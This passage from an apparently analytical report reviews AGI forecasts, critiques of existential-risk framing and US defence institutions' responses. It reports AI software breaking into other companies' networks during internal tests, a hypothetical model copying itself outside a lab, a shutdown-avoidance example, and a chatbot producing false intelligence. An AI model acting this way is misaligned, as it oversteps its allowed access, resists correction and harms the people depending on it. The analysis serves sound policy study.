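The AI Futures Project had revised its forecast nine days earlier, mainly because of METR's findings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that Anthropic was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. (If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling, the multiplier is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. The forecasters now expected that in 2027 a company would probably be able to replace its whole human research staff with AI and get better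 results.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports an even more alarming estimate. Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who had recently joined OpenAI's board, saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slowed down. In another interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly over how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

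The table sets their estimates beside those of Christiano and the AI Futures Project.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
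| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts vary partly because they are for different events. An AI that could do all white-collar work might still be unable to overthrow a government.

Erdil may have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. But underestimates of 18 months of progress are only weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 is too late.

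The early forecasts have a more specific weakness. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI superb at AI research might still lack the data to become superb at diplomacy or running a factory, where each attempt takes months and nobody scores the result. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually expect the delay at this step, and Anthropic's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts.

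Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive call for caution because they can shift by years within a few months, in either direction, and so cannot be precise. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how its host recorded a video on why experts' forecasts had lengthened, and how they began to shorten again before he published it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that in about three months he went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade or more to expecting it by 2030. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, suggests that the anxious and competitive culture around the leading laboratories amplifies every concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected.

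### Which claims survived?

JASON's prediction that deep learning might affect AGI only modestly has failed. The general-purpose models of 2026 are deep networks improved with reinforcement learning, which the panel had listed among the other promising methods. Whatever still separates these models from AGI, most of the progress towards it came from these techniques rather than from the small research area called AGI, where the panel was looking for it.

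Several narrower claims have held up. Stephen Smith was right when he told the White House that AlphaGo did not have transferable intelligence. All 80 of Etzioni's fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. The Stanford panel was right that no machine of 2016 had lasting goals of its own, and its forecast for the near future also held for some years. By 2026 AI agents could pursue a task for many hours, although people normally set the task. It is not yet known whether AI will be an imminent threat at any point before 2030.

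It is too early to say whether the central forecast was right, because "at least decades" from 2016 have not yet passed and the 20 years in Holdren and Smith's letter end in 2036. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, both forecasts will have been correct. But a probability can be judged before the deadline, and "very unlikely" was too confident given what experts were saying in 2016. It looks even more so now. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of Patel's two guests, gives a one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, which is a higher standard than the letter's and a much earlier date.

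### Was it reasonable to wait?

Whether waiting was reasonable depends on what officials could have known in 2016. Cancelling fire insurance is a bad decision even if the house never burns down. Similarly, governments may have been wrong to do nothing even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2060, and its arrival in 2027 would not by itself prove them wrong.

They needed to compare the time that preparation would take with the chance of AGI arriving sooner. Suppose that securing laboratories, developing methods of inspection and negotiating an agreement would take 15 years in total. A government that began in 2016 would be ready in 2031, and one that began in 2026 would be ready in 2041. Forecasts available in 2016 imply roughly these chances of AGI arriving before the work was finished:

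| Forecast | Start in 2016 | Start in 2026 | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's median respondent | 30% | 51% | 21 points |
| Their most-cited researchers | 21% | 36% | 15 points |
| "Very unlikely" within 20 years | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

The first two rows assume that the chance rises evenly between the dates the respondents gave. In the last row, "very unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance spread evenly over the 20 years to 2036, plus one percentage point for each year after that.

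Even on the White House's forecast, a ten-year delay adds about six percentage points to the chance of being caught unprepared. Suppose an official thought that an unprepared arrival had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that preparation would prevent only a tenth of those catastrophes. Waiting would still add about a 1 in 1,600 chance of a catastrophe that preparation would have prevented. That is a large risk to accept to save the salaries of a few dozen officials and academics, though it might be sensible to accept it if the alternative were a halt to all AI research.

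The answer also depends on how long preparation takes. If it took two years instead of 15, a ten-year delay would raise the figure in the last row only from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and the government could probably wait to start until it saw AGI coming. Obama's suggestion to watch for benchmarks was reasonable for measures that could be prepared that quickly.

The one real advantage of waiting was that people learn more about a technology as it develops. Nobody in 2016 knew that the leading systems of 2026 would be language models, and a large safety research programme might have spent its money on machines that nobody built. That was a good reason to keep early technical research small and varied. It applies much less to guarding a laboratory against foreign spies or building trust between governments, because those tasks take a long time and are similar whatever kind of AI comes first.

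The forecasts of late 2026 leave less room for delay, but they do not remove the uncertainty. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, but also warns against treating it as the expected outcome. On this view, a plan should neither need more time than that nor fail if the crucial events come later. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that even a two-year programme could easily finish too late. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives an estimate that implies a one-in-five chance of this.

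## Was the existential-risk framing itself a mistake?

Some critics would object to talk of existential risk from AI even if AGI were due next year. They argue that the danger is guesswork, that the case for taking it seriously is a trick with large numbers, that the talk distracts people from harm already happening, or that it gives governments an excuse for secrecy and haste.

### A danger without a number

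Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the complaint about guesswork in a submission to the White House's 2016 consultation. In the submission, which MIRI reprinted, he said it was unclear whether a "runaway malevolent AI" was possible at all. He argued that without "any quantifiable risk", officials should not use alarming terms that made a speculative danger sound like a known one, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. He also warned that frightened officials might delay benefits such as better screening for autism.

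Requiring officials to estimate a threat's probability before they raise an alarm would rule out much ordinary security planning. Terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon in a city, so nobody knows how likely it is, yet governments guard nuclear material and rehearse their response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends the same approach for AI, using scenario analysis. Planners write out a chain of events in which AI threatens national security, then ask whether the government would notice and could respond.

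Suppose an engineer finds on a Saturday that a model has copied itself to computers outside the laboratory. Planners would ask whom the engineer must tell, whether anyone there is on duty at weekends, and who has the legal power to order the computers switched off. The answers are useful whether the chance of such an escape is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Andrew Critch of MIRI recommended a similar "security mindset" to the White House. He pointed out that computer-security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, because they learn more that way than by waiting for an attack.

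People later put numbers on the risk, but these would hardly have satisfied Hagemann, because they are personal judgements with no record of past cases behind them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* cites Paul Christiano's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at more than 10 per cent.

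The lack of a measured probability is a stronger objection to closing down an industry than to running a weekend exercise. Hagemann objected more to the language than to the precautions. He approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's advice to speed up safety research instead of slowing the technology down. He also trusted private developers to deal with the problem. His main example was OpenAI, which said at the time that it had no need to make a financial return but set up a for-profit arm three years later.

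### Does a rogue machine need a mind?

Tim Day, who wrote to the White House for the US Chamber of Commerce, thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding. AI works "within the parameters that humans permit", he said, so it could go rogue only by becoming sentient and acquiring a will of its own. But he wanted people to look closely at the harm humans could do with AI, by accident or on purpose.

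This criticism would have been fair to Lieutenant Colonel Sullivan, who attributed the danger to sentience a few months later, but it misses Bostrom's argument, which applies to a system with almost any goal. For example, a program that scores one point for each parcel it delivers will score less if somebody switches it off at noon. Training that rewards high scores may therefore reinforce anything the program does that makes a shutdown less likely, even if the program feels nothing.

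Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought the public had a false idea of superintelligence, but even he told the White House that loss of control of AI was "no different from" loss of control of other autonomous systems. Such a loss can be dangerous without any intent on the system's part, as when an autopilot flies an aircraft into a mountain.

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Biddle disliked that people inferred bad intentions in computers from these incidents, and compared the tests to a guided missile veering off course. He was right that nobody needs to assume malice, but a stray missile usually misses because a part has failed. OpenAI's software broke into a rival's servers to complete a task that engineers had set,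 which is closer to what Bostrom had described.

### Fuller on Pascal's wager

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, objected to the form of the argument in a March 2016 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He had co-written a book in favour of a "proactionary principle", on which people should take risks for the sake of progress and learn from the results, so he was not opposed to new technology.

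Fuller accepted that Bostrom did not want to stop AI research. But he thought "a growing trade" in managing existential risks had led some observers to wonder whether stopping would be better. The precautionary principle, a rule for acting against serious environmental and health dangers before the evidence is complete, was becoming a general view of the world.

Fuller compared the reasoning about existential risk to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a doubter should choose to believe in God, because the possible reward is infinite, and any chance above zero, however small, multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Fuller thought existential risk had the same appeal, with a terrible outcome making up psychologically for a very low probability.

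If only people now alive count, the comparison fails, because the possible loss is finite. It fits better if future generations count too. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 trillion descendants, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A government would then have to treat that chance as worse than an accident certain to kill 5,000 people. Most ministers would not accept that, and they would be right to be suspicious.

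The usual answer to Pascal's wager is that he considered only one god, when another might reward honest doubters. The argument for slowing AI down has the same problem. Slowing it down might have a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but also a tiny chance of causing it, for instance by delaying a cure for an engineered disease. The huge number of future lives at stake multiplies both chances, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on which chance is larger, which nobody knows.

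Fuller's objection is a good reason to reject Barrat's claim that any chance above zero demands serious attention. It does not defeat the argument if the chance is anything like the 5 per cent in the 2008 Oxford survey, since people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. Fuller assumed that the event was very unlikely, but its likelihood was the main question in dispute.

He also thought the argument got human intelligence wrong. He wrote that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate humanity, and not so weak that they could never recover from their mistakes. He offered little evidence for either claim. The first may be true of nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence would be more capable than the people who built it, so it would not be bound by the limits of their ingenuity.

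Humanity's recovery from every disaster so far supports the second claim less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. People would see an unbroken record of recovery whether or not such disasters were likely. According to Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Bostrom and his colleagues gave this observation selection effect as one reason for the neglect of the subject.

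### Planning for the day after

Fuller wanted people to go back to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND and a model for Dr Strangelove. Kahn asked how survivors could rebuild after a thermonuclear war, which in Fuller's account might kill 25 to 50 per cent of the world's population. Kahn wanted governments to develop the technology for rebuilding before a war began. Fuller thought this more politically practical than trying to prevent the war, say through unilateral disarmament.

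In an earlier essay for the IEET, from September 2015, Fuller had already argued that a disaster that killed many people but not everyone was much more likely than total annihilation. He now added three reasons to prepare for recovery:

- The preparations pay off even if the disaster never comes. Fuller credited Cold War planning with the internet and much of Silicon Valley's wealth.
- Survivors could rebuild faster than their ancestors had built. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had noticed that countries which industrialised late could learn from the pioneers and skip some of their steps.
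- Nobody can foresee every danger. Archaeologists distinguish "reliable" tools, made to withstand every expected stress, from "maintainable" ones, which are easy to repair when something unexpected happens. Fuller wanted a maintainable society.

He was especially worried about trends that are harmless on their own but might combine to do harm. He proposed that social scientists describe such scenarios to experts and ordinary people, and ask them what they would lose that was vital to human life. Governments could then pay for inventions to restore or strengthen those things.

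The historical evidence is weaker than Fuller suggests. Paul Baran of RAND designed a communications network to survive a nuclear attack, but the Pentagon built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, mainly so that researchers could share expensive computers. Washington did not follow most of Kahn's advice. Congress never paid for a national system of shelters, and the country relied on deterrence. Gerschenkron's latecomers could buy machines and borrow money from richer countries, which survivors of a worldwide disaster could not do.

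The proposal itself is still sensible for a wide range of AI disasters. A disaster that killed half the people alive in 2016 would have left about 3.7 billion, roughly the population of 1970. Survivors would have needed seed, spare parts and printed manuals. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that disabled the electricity grid for a month, would require hospitals that can work without a network and engineers who can run a power station by hand.

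Such preparations might even help prevent a loss of control. If a country's hospitals, banks and power stations cannot work without an AI system, its government will hesitate to switch the system off, even when it has good reason to. Fuller's distinction applies to AI systems too. JASON had found that engineers could not test a deep network against every possible input, so nobody could build one that was reliable in the archaeologists' sense. A system that people can interrupt and correct would be maintainable, and Bostrom's institute wanted to develop such a system.

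Recovery planning, however, cannot help after extinction, because no one would be left to use the seed stores and manuals. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the people alive in 2016 would still have left 74 million, far more than lived on Earth at the end of the last ice age.

Recovery also requires the disaster to end. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out or somebody surrenders, and then rebuilding can begin. A superintelligence that had escaped control would still be there afterward, perhaps using the land and electricity that survivors needed. Permanent loss of control might not even look like a disaster. Everyone could have food and housing while a machine made all the important decisions and nobody could overrule it. The power stations and hospitals would be intact, so Kahn's engineers would have nothing to repair. Fuller's advice is therefore a good addition to prevention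 but can't replace it.

### Does it distract from existing harm?

In 2016 professional societies of AI researchers worried that the public misunderstood AI. Smith feared that this would lead governments to curb useful research. Sven Koenig, who wrote to the White House for ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, blamed journalists who quoted "celebrity non-experts" and borrowed scenarios from science fiction. He also argued that people who overestimate AI's abilities may use it carelessly, in situations where they should not use it at all.

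An American intelligence analyst seems to have done that ten years later. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. According to the CNN account quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report more closely. They found that an analyst at special operations command had used AI to produce it, and that a chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*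 adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

In The Intercept, Biddle used the incident to accuse the technology industry, politicians and the media of worrying about the wrong thing. He wrote that they were all asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but few were asking the Defense Department. He argued that accounts of how a language model might kill everyone remained vague, while the incident was a recent case in which AI "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species".

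Biddle overstates the case. One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but human extinction would still have required the boarding party to provoke China, the fighting to turn nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. Biddle also keeps the existential framing he criticises and changes only the cause. His more modest point is sound. The usual safeguard against military AI is to keep a person in charge of each decision, but here people were in charge throughout and still made plans based on a false claim from a chatbot.

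Other writers had the same worry about nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) criticises how much attention and money go to the fear of machines launching missiles. Language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises in one widely reported study at King's College London, but the article argues that no leader would hand over that decision. It argues that AI raises the danger by making rivals feel insecure, misleading decision-makers and giving them less time. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and respond, but weapons that use AI to steer around sensors could cut this to less than ten. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that too much information could overwhelm leaders in a crisis.

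These are strong reasons to work on existing military AI. They would show that the fear of superintelligence was a distraction only if attention to one problem reduced attention to the other. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, comes closest to claiming this. She found it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as public anger about AI was growing, and called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding the subject of harms people already knew about. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. Her own examples also weaken the claim of distraction. Bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres were gaining support while warnings of extinction were at their loudest, so the warnings had evidently not stopped other complaints.

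The two concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways that systems well short of human ability could make other existential dangers worse, and the Chinese ship is a plausible example. An officer who cannot tell where a chatbot got its information faces a small version of the control problem. But the two concerns still compete for staff. A ministry with ten people who understand AI has to decide how many will check intelligence software this year and how many will prepare for a system that does not yet exist.

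Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to the belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They find this belief among AI executives, and also among some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The three researchers still expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. They think making AI share human aims is only one defence among many, and that the most neglected is resilience, or society's ability to absorb damage and carry on.

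This is close to Fuller's position, but they do not dismiss the danger as he did. They also assume that very capable models will be widely available, so a government cannot rely on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. Their argument is weakest for a system that has escaped control, because some of the obstacles that slow AI down, such as regulations and professional standards, affect only those who obey them. A machine making a poison would not have to wait years for clinical trials, as a drug company does. It would still need laboratories, materials and time, so resilience could give people a chance to respond, but could not guarantee success.

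### When officials call it security

Officials can more easily ask for secret budgets and quick decisions if they call the export of AI chips a matter of national survival instead of a trade question, which other people can debate in terms of jobs and profits. Scholars call this change securitisation. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group that includes the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver.

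*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) calls the first step in securitization a "securitizing move". A political actor declares that something threatens the existence of a nation, a regime or a set of values, and claims that the urgency justifies going beyond normal procedures. The move works only if other people accept the claim. Calling something a securitizing move doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary, since politicians can make such moves about real threats too. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that such claims about AI will become more persuasive as the technology gets closer to giving a decisive military advantage.

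Researchers have found the pattern in AI policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 statements by American government agencies, scientific organisations and media. They identified two main ways of talking about AI as a security matter, one of which concentrates on threats from particular adversaries. The sample is too small to show much about how common this language is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have used this reasoning too. When the federal government asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, Amazon replied that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" served national security best.

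In 2016, Hagemann and Smith feared that alarm about AI would hold research back. By October 2026, however, the Trump administration could oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treated American leadership in AI as a security imperative, according to Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026). In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) complained that calling AI a national security issue gave it the status of nuclear weapons and put it beyond the public's reach. He preferred the view of American intelligence agencies, which in his account thought AI simply magnified existing threats.

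The framing causes trouble because "existential" has two meanings. Bostrom meant a threat to humanity, whereas a security official usually means a threat to the state. Losing the race is the disaster if the nation is at stake, but if humanity is at stake, the race itself may be the disaster because it encourages everyone to take fewer precautions. Zweibelson conflates the two meanings when he urges military leaders to see competition between countries over AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization".

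Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, discusses "macrosecuritisation", scholars' term for treating humanity as the thing to protect. This framing gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but it can also justify extreme measures, because someone who claims to be saving all future generations can dismiss almost any objection as trivial. *Democratising Risk* criticises an influential approach to existential risk under which people have an overwhelming duty to avoid catastrophe, "including through exceptional actions".

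The best reply to these objections is that only states can enforce limits on AI. A charity can publish an open letter and a company can slow its own work, but neither can make a competitor slow down. Governments can search a laboratory, block a shipment of chips or prosecute a director. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a security problem alongside terrorism and competition between states, and many of its remedies, such as export controls, need a government. Keeping the subject away from security officials would leave these powers unused.

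Describing AI risk in security terms doesn't have to lead to secrecy. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups advanced AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as "security-critical" sectors, and proposes a legal system for handling AI incidents, overseen by a government agency. Aviation is an encouraging model because investigators publish what they learn from crashes, and every airline can use it. But the proposal covers systems after their public release, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests, so a government would have to extend the rules to internal testing.

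A weakness of the reply is that the states with the power to impose limits are also the ones in the race. A defence ministry could test its proposals by asking whether they would still make sense if its own country's laboratory lost control. Compulsory incident reports and independent inspections would pass this test. A secret programme to build superintelligence first would make such an accident more likely and leave fewer people able to foresee it.

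## What have defence and security institutions done about it since 2016?

Governments wrote far more about advanced AI in the ten years after the White House and JASON set superintelligence aside, but defence institutions wrote mostly about rivals. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, distinguishes the familiar race with China for economic and military supremacy from the race towards AGI or superintelligence itself, which he calls "alien to our strategic thinking". A document can treat AGI as urgent and still deal only with China, so a useful test is whether it includes measures that would help if a country's own laboratory lost control of its AI.

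### From The Hague to Bletchley Park

In May 2017, four months after JASON's study, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, which Stephan De Spiegeleire, Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs wrote for small and medium-sized armed forces. They complained that most defence studies jumped straight from AI to autonomous weapons. They also noted that many experts expected superintelligence within defence organisations' long-term planning horizons, and wanted those organisations to start exploring its risks and opportunities.

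The point about planning horizons is a good answer to officials who thought the danger too distant to affect policy. A navy that ordered a frigate in 2017 might expect to use it into the 2050s, past 2040, the year by which the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving. But De Spiegeleire and his colleagues proposed only exploration and no particular precaution, and a think tank cannot commit a ministry to either.

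The American security establishment focused on military readiness and competition in AI rather than on superintelligence. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, the former Deputy Defense Secretary. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. Superintelligence played almost no part in their recommendations. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and government spending on AI research outside defence to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and they opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons.

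The commissioners did take control seriously in a narrower sense. They devoted a chapter to establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems, the verification problem JASON had described. They also wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. The agreement was an achievement, but it covers only that decision and would not help people control a machine that was causing harm elsewhere.

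In Britain, civilian officials addressed the longer-term danger sooner. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ministers wrote that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was one sentence in a plan mainly about economic growth, but five years earlier the House of Commons committee had reached no verdict on general AI.

The biggest change in tone came from outside government. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the charity that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction, and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Sven Koenig had blamed the worry on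 "celebrity non-experts" in 2016, but that could not explain why experts such as Hinton and Bengio now shared it.

The statement contains no probability, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It is strong evidence that leading researchers had come to regard the concern as respectable, but only weak evidence of how large the risk is. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the subject very carefully. In June he announced an international summit.

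The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They warned that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both signed, so they had now agreed in writing that loss of control was a possible danger.

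The Bletchley signatories promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build. The most useful result was that Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Both institutes belonged to civilian departments, the science department in Britain and the Commerce Department in the United States. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

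In November 2024, a year after Bletchley, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress about China, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners suggested long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence procurement. The recommendation does not address how to keep the resulting system under control.

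JASON had recommended only modest research on AGI because the field was not advancing. Once AGI looked close, that advice was no longer a reason against doing more, but Congress still did not set up a crash programme.

### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Congress created a committee instead. The idea came from Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) on 31 July 2025. A revised version became law on 18 December as part of the annual act that authorises defence spending, in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The two texts share many of their phrases, but they differ on several points that bear on control:

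| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Reducing risk | "Ethical and policy guardrails" for adoption | Technical guardrails as well, and a policy on governing advanced AI and reducing its risks |
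| Human control | Not mentioned | Guardrails to preserve human decisions, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's bill dealt mainly with how the Pentagon could adopt AGI and defend itself against an adversary's version. The final text keeps both aims, and nearly all of its provisions on control are new. It does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's news report on the House-Senate compromise, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, borrowed a definition from IBM.

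The missing definition of AGI may do little harm. Congress told the committee to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including but not limited to those that approach or achieve AGI, so the committee can start work without first settling what AGI is. This is an improvement on the 2016 plan, which was only to watch for milestones.

The committee has two chairs: the Deputy Secretary, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance are also members, as is the department's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add representatives from other parts of the department and its innovation centres. People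 this senior can move budgets and give orders, but they have little spare time, and none of the listed offices exists to prevent loss of control.

In plainer words than the law's, their duties are to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and for reducing its risks
- forecast how the technologies that could lead to AGI will develop
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
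- study how advanced AI in the department's networks could affect future commanders
- devise a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals
- analyse the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI, and develop ways to counter it

In the strategy for adoption, the committee must describe guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse, but only "to the extent practical". An officer could read that qualification as permission to remove people from decisions that an enemy's machines make faster, a choice Kenneth Payne thought commanders would face. The committee must also assess how AI would affect commanders' oversight, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

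An officer who overrules a targeting program that has picked the wrong building and an engineer who shuts down a superintelligence would both be using this capability. Congress wrote the clause for commanders and for AI that the department adopts, and Section 1535 does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". If a model escaped from a company's data centre in California, the section would give the committee no power to respond, although its members could plan for such an event under their general duty to reduce risk.

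The Secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. It is unclear whether the committee has met. Under the law it should have held at least two meetings by October 2026, but there seems to be no public account of one. This is only weak evidence that the meetings did not happen, because nobody has to announce them and senior officers often discuss future weapons in private. The January report may show whether they took place.

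The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027. If AI becomes able to replace a company's whole research staff during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the committee will report shortly before the most important developments and close soon after them.

### What members of Congress wanted to know

A month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War. The letter appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks noted that many experts expected AI to match or surpass people soon, including at AI research. He thought it wise for the department to prepare for both rapid and slow progress. Most officials had not conceded that much in 2016.

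Banks then proposed six subjects for the committee, all concerning China. One was "rapid capability amplification", an official's term for Good's intelligence explosion. He asked whether it could give one side a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for it, and how Americans would find out, but not whether anyone could control the result.

Banks also wanted to know how well the United States could detect secret Chinese data centres, and whether electricity use, cooling equipment or chip deliveries would reveal them. He asked for this research to avoid being surprised by a rival, but it would be just as useful for a treaty to slow AI down, because inspectors would look for much the same signs.

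In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would run war games on how AGI could cause a sudden crisis, then write plans for dealing with one, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. They would also look for gaps in the department's legal powers.

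This resembles the exercise about a model that escapes on a Saturday. Few other American defence proposals have called for rehearsing an accident with AGI. Generals and admirals would also take a course that included "safety, alignment, and control challenges" in military AI. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience.

But Harrigan also wanted officials to assess the value of a secure, centralised project in which the Pentagon would develop AGI itself. That assessment would be a first step towards the programme that the US-China commission had recommended. The amendment would therefore have officials prepare for an accident while also studying a project to build the kind of system that might cause one. It was a proposal, and many amendments to the defence bill never become law.

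### The administration's strategies

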